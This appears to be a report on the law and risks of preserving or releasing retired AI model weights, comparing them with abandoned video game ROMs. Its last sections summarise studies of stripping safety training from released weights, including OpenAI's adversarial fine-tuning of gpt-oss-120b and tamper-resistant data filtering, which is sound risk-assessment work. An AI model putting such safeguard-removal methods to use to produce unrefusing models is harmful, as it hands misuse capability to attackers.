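The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* argues that copyright and trade secret law both offer weak protection for weights, which leaves contracts as "the last real line of defence". That may be true of open-weight models, whose developers have given up secrecy. But the argument understates the protection of hosted models, because trade secret law can apply to a thief who never signed a contract.

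Ordinary users of a hosted model also agree to terms of service. Google's terms for Gemini, for example, forbid trying to extract the model's weights. A user who breaks such terms could lose their account and perhaps be sued.

Breaking into a developer's computers is a crime in most countries, whatever the intruder takes. The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which has limited reach over insiders. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled for a police officer who had used a database he was allowed to search, but for a corrupt purpose. An employee with permission to open the weights might therefore not violate the act by copying them, but would still be bound by trade secret law and their contract.

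### Export controls

Governments restrict the export of some technology to protect national security. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which put model weights under such controls for the first time. It covered closed weights from models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers would have needed a licence to export them to most countries. The rule exempted published weights.

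The department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before most companies had to comply. The rule therefore does not restrict retired models today. Sanctions and the controls on helping foreign weapons programmes may still apply to someone who sends weights to certain recipients.

By contrast, China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases and promises simpler licensing for new open-source releases. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance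 until the final list takes effect.

If the draft becomes law in this form, it should have little effect on people who re-upload Chinese open-weight models. A Chinese company that wanted to publish an old hosted model might need a licence, and an employee who leaked one could be charged with an export violation in addition to any other liability.

### What AI safety laws require of developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer, including by their own staff. Read naturally, "unreleased" includes the weights of a retired hosted model, since the public used the model but never received its weights. The statute's definition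 of catastrophic risk also covers the "storage" of a model, which suggests that a developer cannot ignore a model it no longer serves.

SB 53 requires developers to report certain incidents to California within 15 days, but theft of weights, or unauthorised access to them, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company whose retired model's weights were stolen might therefore have no duty to tell the state until someone was killed or injured. Many retired models also fall outside the law because their training used less computing than its threshold. Meta reported about 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B, less than half the threshold.

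New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to report stolen or accidentally released weights if the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no such harm had occurred yet. Later amendments brought the act much closer to SB 53, and it now appears to require developers to report a weight theft only if the theft leads to death or injury. This reading needs to be checked against the amended text before a developer relies on it.

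The EU has the clearest rule about what happens after retirement. Article 55 of the AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category that the act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply, commits signatories to protecting a model, even after they end the service, until its weights are publicly available for download or securely deleted.

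The code exempts a model from these security measures if it is less capable than at least one model the public can already download. A company may therefore stop applying them to an old hosted model once a more capable open-weight model is available. Archivists may find the exemption useful in negotiations, because it shows that European regulators consider the theft of such a model less serious. The exemption does not give anyone permission to publish the weights.

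The code also gives developers a reason to delete old models, which preservationists may dislike. A developer that must pay to guard an old model can end the expense by publishing or deleting it, and deletion is less risky for the company.

All three laws regulate developers. None makes it an offence for a member of the public to have a copy of a model.

### Claims by people whose work trained the model

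Copyright in the training data may prevent a developer from publishing even its own retired model. Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data closely enough to reproduce them. If the weights contain a copy of a song, anyone who distributes the weights may be distributing the song. TechnoLlama's *Persistence of memorization* describes this as the most important current dispute in AI copyright, because the argument would make any release of such a model an infringement.

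The Munich Regional Court accepted much of the argument on 11 November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT reproduced in reply to simple prompts. The court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form and that this was itself a reproduction under copyright law. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* explains that the court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI's appeal is pending.

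OpenAI relied on an exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them by computer. The court held that this exception covers copies made while assembling a training set but not works that end up inside the model, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*.

The same court went further on 31 July 2026 in GEMA's case against Suno, whose model generates music. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) reports that the court found copies of the six disputed songs in versions of the model on German servers. Suno argued that the weights held only general patterns and that GEMA had forced the results by entering some prompts more than 100 times. The court replied that the prompts were simple and that the model, not the user, determined most of the output.

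According to Conventus Law, the court held that a model has memorised a work if its weights retain part of the content itself, even if they do not hold an exact copy. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* adds that the court banned Suno from offering the model in Germany. This judgment is not final either.

On this reasoning, if a model has memorised songs, a platform that stored it on a German server would have a copy of the songs there, and a person who offered the model for download could be liable too. Both would also have fewer ways to fix the problem than the original developer, because OpenAI can filter the answers its servers send out, but a distributor cannot add a filter to a file already on someone else's computer.

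A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached a result that favours people who distribute weights. Getty Images had sued Stability AI for using its photographs to train Stable Diffusion. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* notes that Getty dropped its training claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. That also ended its database right claim.

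Getty was left with a claim of secondary infringement, which covers people who import or deal in an "infringing copy" that somebody else made. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as software, could be an infringing copy. But she held that the model's weights were not an infringing copy and did not contain one (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026).

The Decoder describes the German and British courts as taking opposite sides, but they also considered different facts. GEMA showed that simple prompts produced recognisable lyrics, whereas Getty did not argue that Stable Diffusion's weights contained its photographs. Getty argued instead that a model is an infringing copy if making it involved copyright infringement, whatever the file contains afterwards. A British judge who saw evidence like GEMA's might reach a different conclusion.

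The judge gave Getty permission to appeal because the point was new and the appeal had a real prospect of success (High Court, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*). The hearing is scheduled for November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026). If Getty wins, the result could be broader than the Munich rulings, because dealing in a model might be unlawful even if the model had memorised nothing.

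*Like Company v Google*, the first generative AI case before the EU's Court of Justice, may not settle the matter. In a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar recommended that the court reject the questions about training as inadmissible, partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained its models on the Hungarian publisher's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) still discusses training and the trained model, but describes some of his views as provisional.

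US law is also unsettled. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues that the Copyright Act does not clearly say whether weights are a copy of the works used in training. It suggests that a model could contain a copy of a work if people can reliably reproduce the work from it. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), an expert could not get Meta's Llama models to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) points out that the judge in that case did not analyse whether the weights were copies.

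How much a model has memorised varies by model and by work, so a developer or archive should test a retired model for memorised material before releasing it. Releasing it free or as "open source" would not remove the copyright problem. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, argues that open developers should meet the same copyright standards as everyone else, with a narrow safe harbour for non-profit research that limits access to verified researchers.

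### A ROM and a set of hosted weights compared

The table applies to a game that its publisher once sold on cartridges and a model whose weights only the developer and its partners have ever had.

| Law | ROM of a discontinued game | Weights of a withdrawn hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright in the file | Clearly applies, usually for 95 years in the US | Doubtful in the US and EU; a stronger but untested claim in the UK |
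| EU database right | Rarely relevant | Probably does not apply, because training creates the numbers |
| Trade secret law | Normally irrelevant, because the publisher sold the game to the public | Applies while the weights are secret and valuable; strongest against the leaker and weak against late downloaders |
| Contract | Seldom binds someone who bought a second-hand cartridge | Binds employees, partners and early customers, but not strangers |
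| US ban on bypassing access controls | Applies if the game has a lock, with exemptions for some owners and institutions | Applies only if copyright covers the weights or something else behind the lock |
| Computer intrusion law | Not relevant to copying one's own cartridge | Applies to anyone who breaks into the developer's or a partner's systems |
| Export controls | Almost never relevant | The US withdrew its rule on weights in 2025; China proposed controls in 2026 |
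| AI safety law | Does not apply | The largest developers must protect weights; the EU code continues this duty after retirement |
| Other people's copyright | Licensed music, characters or code may need separate permission | Memorised works may make distribution unlawful in Germany; appeals are pending there and in the UK |

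## Which unlicensed copies are pursued and which are tolerated

Most people who share discontinued games never hear from the copyright owner, but a few have owed millions of dollars. The same law applies to all of them, and the outcome depends on whether the owner chooses to enforce it.

### The 1997 letters and Home of the Underdogs

In October 1997, the Interactive Digital Software Association (IDSA), now the Entertainment Software Association, sent letters to the Abandonware Ring. Most of the ring's sites closed, but the letters drew attention to the idea of abandonware, and new sites soon outnumbered the original ones.

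Superjump's *The Unsung Heroes of Game Preservation, Part 1* says that most abandonware sites followed a shared code of conduct. Home of the Underdogs, one of the best known, told visitors that it claimed no rights in the games, believed their publishers had discontinued them, and would remove any game if that belief proved wrong.

Sarinee Achavanuntakul, a Thai business student in the United States, started the site in October 1998. Her copy of *Sword of the Samurai*, a 1989 game, had worn out, and the publisher could not replace it. According to a history republished by TechSpot, her free web host twice deleted the site without warning, the second time when it had grown to about 400 games. Fans then offered permanent hosting, and the site eventually covered more than 5,000 games.

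In November 2000 the IDSA asked the company that had registered Home of the Underdogs' domain name to remove the site. Achavanuntakul took down hundreds of games as a gesture of goodwill. The site's *The ESA Saga Continues* explains that most of them gradually went back up after industry insiders said some IDSA members no longer cared enough about their old games to prosecute anyone. When the IDSA sent a formal notice in June 2001, the site removed about 320 games, many of them for the second time.

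The IDSA doesn't seem to have looked at the site closely. Its complaint alleged "illegal sale", although the downloads were free, and listed *Darklands*, although the site only linked to a shop for that game. After protests, the IDSA changed "sale" to "downloads". The original site closed in 2009 because its volunteers could not pay for hosting.

### The Internet Archive and sites with permission

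In 2013 the Internet Archive began offering old console games that run in a web browser through an emulator. In December 2014 it added thousands of games for DOS, the operating system of most early PCs. The archive describes the collection as a resource for scholarship and research, but anyone can play, and the browser must download a copy of a game to run it. None of the US preservation exemptions covers such public access.

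No game publisher appears to have sued the archive over these games. Book publishers, however, sued it over scans of books they were selling as e-books. Record companies sued it in 2023 over its recordings of old 78-rpm discs, listing songs they still offered on streaming services, and settled in September 2025. Game publishers have not explained why they leave the archive alone, but suing a non-profit library over a game from 1985 would bring them bad publicity and little money.

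Some sites have avoided the problem of unlicensed copying by asking owners for permission. World of Spectrum, which collects software for a British home computer of the 1980s, obtained permission from many developers and withheld games whose owners refused. It once received a takedown notice and got it withdrawn. The designer Jeff Minter and the publisher Gremlin Interactive are among the owners who have let abandonware sites distribute their games. These permissions are better evidence of what owners will agree to than their failure to object to unlicensed copies.

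### Nintendo's lawsuits

Nintendo has been the most active enforcer. In July 2018 it sued Jacob Mathias, the operator of LoveROMs and LoveRETRO, which offered ROMs of older Nintendo games. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney's *Nintendo Commences Legal Battle Against Real World Bowser* (2021) puts the two sites' audience at more than 17 million visitors a month. Mathias quickly took both sites offline. According to the copyright news site TorrentFreak (2018), he and his wife then admitted infringement and agreed to hand over the domain names and all their Nintendo games and emulators.

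The US District Court for the District of Arizona's *Final Judgment* (2018) orders the couple and their company, with their consent, to pay $12,230,000. TorrentFreak suspected they would pay much less and that Nintendo wanted a number large enough to deter other sites. Film studios had done something similar with the file-sharing service Hotfile, which accepted an $80 million judgment but privately settled for $4 million.

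Nintendo's litigation deterred EmuParadise before it produced a judgment. In August 2018 the site, which had offered ROMs for 18 years, removed them all for fear that Nintendo would sue it next. It kept its emulators and game guides.

Matthew Storman, who ran RomUniverse, fought Nintendo's lawsuit without a lawyer. His site offered free downloads and charged $30 a year for faster, unlimited ones. TorrentFreak (2021) reported that the site earned $30,000 to $36,000 in 2019, his main income. Nintendo asked for more than $15 million. In May 2021 the judge awarded it $35,000 for each of 49 works and $400,000 for misuse of trademarks, a total of $2,115,000.

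The judge at first refused an injunction because Storman had already closed the site. GamesRadar's *Nintendo issues injunction against ROM site owner* (2021) reports that the court granted one after he failed to make payments of $50 a month, and gave him until 17 August to destroy his copies. Money can hardly have been Nintendo's reason for suing, since he would have needed about 3,500 years to pay at that rate.

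Nintendo's later cases mostly concern the Switch, a console it was still selling games for. On 26 February 2024 it sued Tropic Haze, the company behind the Switch emulator Yuzu. Nintendo alleged that people had used Yuzu to play a new *Zelda* game a week and a half before its release, and had already downloaded more than a million pirated copies. Tropic Haze settled a week later for $2.4 million and stopped work on Yuzu. It also had to abandon Citra, an emulator for the Nintendo 3DS, an older console whose online shop had already closed. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2024) notes that a settlement is not binding precedent, so the case did not change the law on emulators. Several other emulator developers quit anyway.

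In July 2025 the FBI seized the domains of several sites offering pirated console games. That September Ryan Daly, who sold modified Switch consoles and devices for playing pirated games, agreed to a $2 million judgment in favour of Nintendo.

A year later a court ordered a man known online as Archbox to pay Nintendo $4.5 million, the legal maximum of $150,000 for each of 30 Switch games. Nintendo accused him of running or promoting a network of "Pirate Shops". He never answered the lawsuit, so the allegations never went to trial (Gamereactor, *A Permanent Injunction Follows Nintendo's $4.5 Million Judgment*, 2026).

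Nintendo also uses takedown notices, which cost far less than lawsuits. *Nintendo just went nuclear on Switch emulators (again)* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that seven notices removed more than 400 repositories related to Switch emulators from GitHub in a single day in August 2026. The removed repositories included all 311 copies in the network of Suyu, an emulator that became popular after Yuzu closed. *Nintendo's Latest Volley Of DMCA Takedowns Wipes Over 200 Nintendo Switch Projects* (Parker, 2026) reports another round in November, which also covered software for chips installed in the console to bypass its locks.

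### What the targets had in common

The best predictor of a lawsuit is who owns the game. Nintendo, which keeps using its characters for decades, brought all the civil cases above. Other companies also object. In June 2024 a long-running ROM site removed many games after requests from Nintendo, Sega, Lego and the Entertainment Software Association.

The market for reissues also affects which copies companies pursue. In 2016 and 2017, Nintendo released miniature versions of two of its old consoles with games built in. It sued LoveROMs two months before it began offering its 1980s games to Switch subscribers. The ColecoVision and Intellivision both date from around 1980, but unlicensed copies of ColecoVision games have been much easier to find, largely because a company was still selling Intellivision games.

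Revenue makes a site a more attractive target and makes it harder for the operator to claim good intentions. But Home of the Underdogs received notices even though it gave its games away, and Storman's small income did not protect him. Audience size probably matters more than revenue, because a copyright owner loses little to a site that few people visit.

The actions since 2024 are weak evidence about abandonware, because most concern games and consoles that were still on sale. The LoveROMs and RomUniverse cases are more relevant, since both sites offered older games. But the public record probably makes owners look more tolerant than they are, because reporters write about lawsuits and rarely report that an operator deleted a game after an emailed request.

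### Tolerated use

*Tolerated Use* (Wu, 2008) defines the term in its title as use that technically infringes copyright but that the owner knows about and ignores.

Whether an owner pursues an unlicensed copy depends mostly on cost. Suppose a lawyer charges $2,000 to find out who owns an old game and write to a website that offers it, and the website costs the owner $100 a year in lost sales. The owner saves money by doing nothing. If a publisher then offers $50,000 for the right to reissue the game and wants the free copies gone, the lawyer's fee is worth paying. Some owners also tolerate copying because it keeps fans interested in a game, or because pursuing fans would look bad.

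Such tolerance gives nobody a right to copy. In *Petrella v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer* (2014), the plaintiff had waited 18 years to sue over the film *Raging Bull*. The US Supreme Court held that her delay did not bar her claim for damages from infringements in the three years before she sued, the period the statute allows. The court saw nothing wrong with an owner waiting to see "whether litigation is worth the candle". Each new infringing copy starts a new three-year period, so a website that still offers a game does not become safe from a lawsuit just because time has passed.

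A website operator has a better defence if the copyright owner misled them, for instance by promising not to sue and then suing, but the owner's silence alone is rarely enough.

The possible damages are also out of proportion to the value of most old games. If the owner registered the copyright in time, a US court can award between $750 and $30,000 per work without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A site that lost a case over 1,000 such games would owe at least $750,000, unless one of the few exceptions applied.

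Wu observed that copyright was becoming an "opt-in" system for widespread copying of this kind, in which people copy freely until the owner objects. He proposed that owners publish a "no action policy" stating which uses they will not pursue. An archive could rely on such a policy, and an owner who had no plans to sue would give up little by publishing one.

### What game developers think, and what GOG has shown

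Many designers have been pleased to see their old games online. Chris Crawford thanked Home of the Underdogs for offering a working version of his *Balance of Power*. Achavanuntakul remembers him saying that designers who had to live off their old creations had only themselves to blame. Chris Taylor, who designed *Total Annihilation*, said four years after its release that he would probably let people share it for free if he owned the copyright.

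Others were less sure. Richard Garriott, the creator of the *Ultima* series, said he would rather see a game on an abandonware site than lost forever, but added that he had no right to print copies of a book for his friends just because it was out of print. Al Lowe, who created *Leisure Suit Larry*, joked that people who wanted free games were "cheap bastards" and then asked to be left alone to download pirated music, as quoted in Slashdot's *The Abandonware Question* (2002).

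Designers can easily tolerate unlicensed copies because most of them don't own their games. The publisher has to consider that an old game might sell again. *Frogger* first appeared in 1981, and a new version was among the ten best-selling computer games of 1999, according to a New York Times article quoted by Gamer.nl.

The online shop GOG has since put much less famous games back on sale. In 2013 it reissued *Conquest: Frontier Wars*, which had been unavailable for ten years. It now sells *Total Annihilation*, the game Taylor would have given away, and *Covert Action*, one of the games listed in the IDSA's 2001 notice. Home of the Underdogs had called the chance that some of those games would be reissued "extremely remote". Gizmodo Australia notes that once a game is back on sale, an unlicensed copy of it is just a pirated game.

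In November 2024 GOG began a programme to preserve 100 games by fixing them to run on modern computers and supplying installers that work without an online service. By February 2026 the programme covered 267 games, and that October it won an international award for digital preservation (EFGAMP's *GOG wins DPC Award* (2026)).

GOG has to make a profit, so it chooses games that people are likely to buy. Achavanuntakul, who admires the company, therefore expects it to neglect early text adventures and war games. Most dormant games will probably never regain their value, but some may, and nobody can reliably predict which. This gives publishers good reason to keep their rights without enforcing most of them.

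Some preservationists believe that tolerated copying is their only remaining option. After Sony announced that it would stop making PlayStation games on disc, the Video Game History Foundation again asked the industry for a legal alternative (Hunt, 2026, *As PlayStation kills physical discs*).

### Why an AI developer would be less tolerant

A publisher reveals few secrets when people copy a game it has already sold to thousands of customers. Competitors who obtained the weights of a hosted model, however, could work out its size and structure, which its successor may share, and estimate what it cost to run. They could also train their own models on its output without limits or fees.

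The old model might also take customers from the new one. A person who plays a 1990 game may well buy a new game too, but a company that uses a model to summarise documents needs only one. Other firms could run the old model and sell access to it for less than the developer charges for its successor. This threat fades as models improve, because a model several generations behind the best free ones would attract few business customers, even if its users were fond of it.

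Liability gives developers another reason to pursue unlicensed copies. Anyone with the weights could test them for memorised songs or books without the filters on the developer's own service, and copyright owners could use the results in court. People harmed by a model's answers might sue its developer even if somebody else was running it. The developer would have a defence if a thief had released the model, but that defence would be weaker if the developer had known about the copies for months and done nothing.

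Under *Petrella*, a copyright owner can wait for years and then sue, but a trade secret can be lost while its owner waits. A developer whose weights have leaked therefore has to act within hours or days, before it knows whether the leak will do any damage.

Enforcement is also easier at first for model weights than for old games. *Super Mario Bros.* takes up about 40 kilobytes, so anyone can host it or attach it to an email. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B are about 20 million times as large. Few websites will store them for free, and a developer can write to all of those sites in an afternoon. Peer-to-peer sharing, in which users download pieces of a file from one another, weakens this advantage, as Meta learned when LLaMA leaked.

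Concern for its reputation could lead a developer either to pursue unlicensed copies or to tolerate them. A leak suggests to business customers and regulators that the company cannot protect its files, and a modified copy might produce offensive material under the company's name. But suing devoted users of an old model would be unpopular. Mistral joked about its leak, which would be harder for a company that sells access to closed models and promises governments that it guards them.

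### What a hosting platform does with a complaint

A US platform that receives a valid copyright notice usually removes the file before investigating the claim, to keep its protection from liability. The uploader can send a counter-notice, and the platform may then restore the file after 10 to 14 working days unless the complainant has gone to court.

An uploader who files a counter-notice must give their name and address and agree to be sued in a US federal court. Someone who re-uploads an open-weight model under the MIT licence can do this with some confidence and attach the licence, but someone who anonymously posts stolen weights almost certainly won't, so the file stays down. Copyright may not cover weights, but that makes little difference when nobody will be in court to argue it. The developer risks little by sending the notice, since the law penalises only knowingly false claims.

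Takedown notices can get material removed even when the claim of ownership behind them is doubtful. The Video Game History Foundation's *We've freed Cookie's Bustle from copyright hell. Here's how* describes a 1999 Japanese game whose real owner nobody can identify. A company called Graceware claimed to own it, and a British trade association sent takedown notices on its behalf against videos, fan art and even chat messages about the game. Large platforms removed much of this material. The foundation found no proof that Graceware owned anything. After the foundation complained, the association suspended the notices, but by 20 April 2026 it had resumed them.

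One of the notices went to Vercel, which hosts part of the foundation's online archive. Vercel listened to the foundation's objections and removed nothing. Hugging Face also kept Stable Diffusion 1.5 online in 2022 while two companies argued over it. A platform can therefore ask for evidence when a complaint looks weak, especially if the uploader has given their name and can produce a licence. It would have little reason to risk hosting a file that the developer says was stolen and that nobody will defend.

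### Whether the custom would carry over

Developers already largely tolerate copies of open-weight models they have taken down. Microsoft has left many copies of its withdrawn models online, and the models' licences give it few grounds to object. Developers are also likely to ignore leaked models that are small and outdated, for the same reasons publishers ignore most old games.

Campaigners should expect the developer of a hosted model, unlike most game publishers, to respond to a release quickly and with every means available. The developer would probably sue or report the person who took the weights, and send notices to every platform that hosted them. If copies kept spreading, it might eventually stop pursuing people who merely downloaded one, as Meta did with LLaMA. From outside, that would look like the tolerance that abandonware sites enjoy, which exists because most game publishers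 never cared enough to pursue them. The developer would have stopped because it was failing to contain the copies.

This prediction rests on little evidence. LLaMA and Miqu are the only well-documented leaks of major language models, and both developers had already shared the weights with outsiders. A developer that had lost interest in a ten-year-old model might react much more mildly.

Anyone who wants to rely on a developer's tolerance can ask for it in writing. A company that has withdrawn an open-weight model with a restrictive or missing licence could adopt Wu's idea by announcing that it will not act against non-commercial archives that keep copies. Such a promise would be useless on its own for a hosted model, because the archives would have no weights to copy.

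## How to estimate the harm from releasing old weights

Someone who copies a discontinued game costs its owner some sales at most, but released weights can harm third parties. A stranger can use a model to write fraudulent messages, imitate a voice or look for flaws in a hospital's software, and the victims may never have heard of the model or its developer. An AI developer that publishes old weights, or tolerates copying of them, is therefore making a decision for other people as well as itself.

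The harm to estimate is the marginal risk, because a release changes little if people can already download an equally capable model. Part of this estimate can be made quickly from dates, and the rest depends on the particular model.

### What a developer can no longer do after a release

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, correct faults and switch the model off. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. People can copy the files and run them on private machines that nobody monitors. Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 within hours of releasing it, but people had already copied the weights.

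Released models are also harder to correct. The operator of a hosted model can fix a fault for every user at once, but a fix to an open-weight model reaches users only if they install it, as Tse and colleagues note. They add that a hosted service can attach a label or hidden marker to all its output, while someone running the weights at home can leave it out. A victim of a faked recording may then have no way to trace it.

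The cost of running the largest models can deter malicious users, as Solaiman and colleagues observe, but it also shuts out poorer researchers. The deterrent weakens as prices fall. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculates that the price of using the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months. Since nobody can withdraw released weights, anyone approving a release has to consider who will be able to afford to run them in five years.

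### Why safeguards may not survive

Some of a hosted model's safeguards are separate programs that check requests and answers on the developer's servers, so they do not come with the weights. Developers also train the model itself to refuse certain requests. This training is part of the weights, but AISI calls it "often easily reversible" for anyone who has them. Tse and colleagues add that people can accidentally weaken it when they train a model further for an innocent purpose.

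People can misuse a model without being able to remove its safeguards themselves. Tse and colleagues describe how a skilled team could alter a model and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A platform or archive therefore has to judge a release by what the most capable people could turn the files into, rather than by how the model behaved for its former customers.

A retired hosted model may be less safe to release than one designed for publication, because its developer expected to keep the server-side checks and may have put less effort into safeguards that work without them. But some popular open-weight models also have few safeguards. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk, tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on tasks in offensive cybersecurity and sensitive areas of biology. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight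 AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Releasing an old model with fragile safeguards adds less danger when newer models with hardly any are already available.

### A first test of marginal risk

Let *a* be the number of months since the withdrawn model last matched the best closed models the public could use. Let *g* be the number of months by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. If *a* is greater than *g*, people can probably already download a model of comparable ability.

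The withdrawn model is about as good as the best closed model of *a* months ago, and the best open-weight model is about as good as the best closed model of *g* months ago. Because the best available closed models have kept improving, the model with the smaller number is better. If *a* is 12 and *g* is 3, the open-weight model is nine months ahead.

Some models were behind the frontier when they launched, so their *a* starts at that lag. For example, a small, cheap model that only matched the best models of eight months earlier has an *a* of eight at launch.

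*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated *g* from a single index of benchmark scores. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier, so *g* was about three months.

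The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It has grown by a day each day since because nobody has released a better open-weight model, and it will shrink suddenly when someone does.

The gap also depends on the ability being tested. On 16 October 2026 the research group Epoch AI, which collects its estimates in *Open-weight models*, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. In September it found a gap of about seven months on a test of following furniture assembly from photographs.

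| What the estimate measures | Date | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open-weight model | 3 December 2026 | About 3 | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Length of task a model can complete | September 2026 | About 4.4 | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity | 16 October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 | AISI |

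Public benchmarks may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten months where they are private. One likely explanation is that some developers train their models on material resembling the public questions. A cautious assessor could therefore set *g* at ten months, and many retired models would still pass.

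### A model retired after a year, and one pulled within days

Suppose a developer launched a frontier model on 1 December 2025 and retired it on 1 December 2026 because a successor had replaced it. Its *a* is 12, which is well above three months for general ability and seven for cybersecurity, and above even the cautious figure of ten. Publishing the weights would probably give people little general ability beyond what they could already download.

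An assessor should then check the result by naming an open-weight model that does the same things. AISI has made this comparison for cybersecurity, using a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released the previous November. So if the retired model in the example was about as good at such attacks as Claude Opus 4.5, people could download a model with similar attack skills six months before the retirement.

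Hardware costs make the old model even less attractive to criminals. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. A criminal with limited money would do better with one of these small models than with a very large model from last year.

Suppose a developer launches a frontier model on 1 December 2026 and withdraws it three days later because it is too good at breaking into computers. Its *a* is almost zero, so it fails the test for every estimate of *g*. A third-party release would give everyone an ability that no open-weight model has.

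If the gaps stay as they are, open-weight models would match this one in general ability in about March 2027 and in cybersecurity in June or July. AISI calls such a gap "preparation time", in which network defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses first. Releasing the weights in December would take those months away from defenders. An archivist loses little by waiting, as long as the developer keeps the files.

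But this estimate is not reliable enough to set a release date in advance. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in cyber ability it saw in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. Developers may also have models stronger than any the public has used. If one of these is withdrawn before general release, the wait would be longer than *g*.

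### What OpenAI found when it tried to make its own model dangerous

The age test compares abilities but does not measure harm. OpenAI studied harm more directly before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained the model further to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Then they compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies.

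In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1. In cybersecurity, every version scored below o3. None of the models, including o3, could complete the simulated network attacks without hints.

According to OpenAI's model card, the company's safety advisers concluded that the altered model had not reached the "High" threshold, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add slightly to the biological capability that open-weight models already offered.

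OpenAI was assessing its own product, and the tests measured steps towards harm rather than harm itself. Wallace and colleagues also did not give the rival open-weight models the same hostile training, but this weakness makes the result more reassuring, because they probably underestimated what people could already do with those models and overestimated what gpt-oss-120b would add.

This method suits a retired model well. The developer has the weights, the training tools and usually the test results from the original launch, so it could run such a study before publishing anything. Someone holding leaked weights would find it much harder to do this credibly, and would have to create a dangerous version of the model to learn how dangerous it could be.

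Wallace and colleagues also warned against considering marginal risk alone. If each developer adds only a little to what is already available, a series of acceptable releases can end in a dangerous one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains the same warning. A model that clearly passes the age test does not advance the open frontier, so this concern applies mostly to releases that narrowly fail the test but that someone defends as only slightly ahead of existing open models.

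### Safeguards that must be built in before training

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a more durable safeguard: whether a model could be kept from learning dangerous biology in the first place. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For some of them, they first removed documents containing terms associated with biological threats, about 8% of the main training text under their stricter filter.

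The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects and much worse on questions about the removed material. They still did poorly on those questions after O'Brien and colleagues tried to undo the filtering by training them on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing kind of text, over 10,000 steps. Safeguards added after a model's initial training failed with less than a tenth as much of this further training.

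The filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied with the question, for example from a web search. No combination of safeguards in the study withstood every combination of attacks. The models were also small, and the researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice and similar questions, which do not directly measure whether a model could help someone cause an outbreak.

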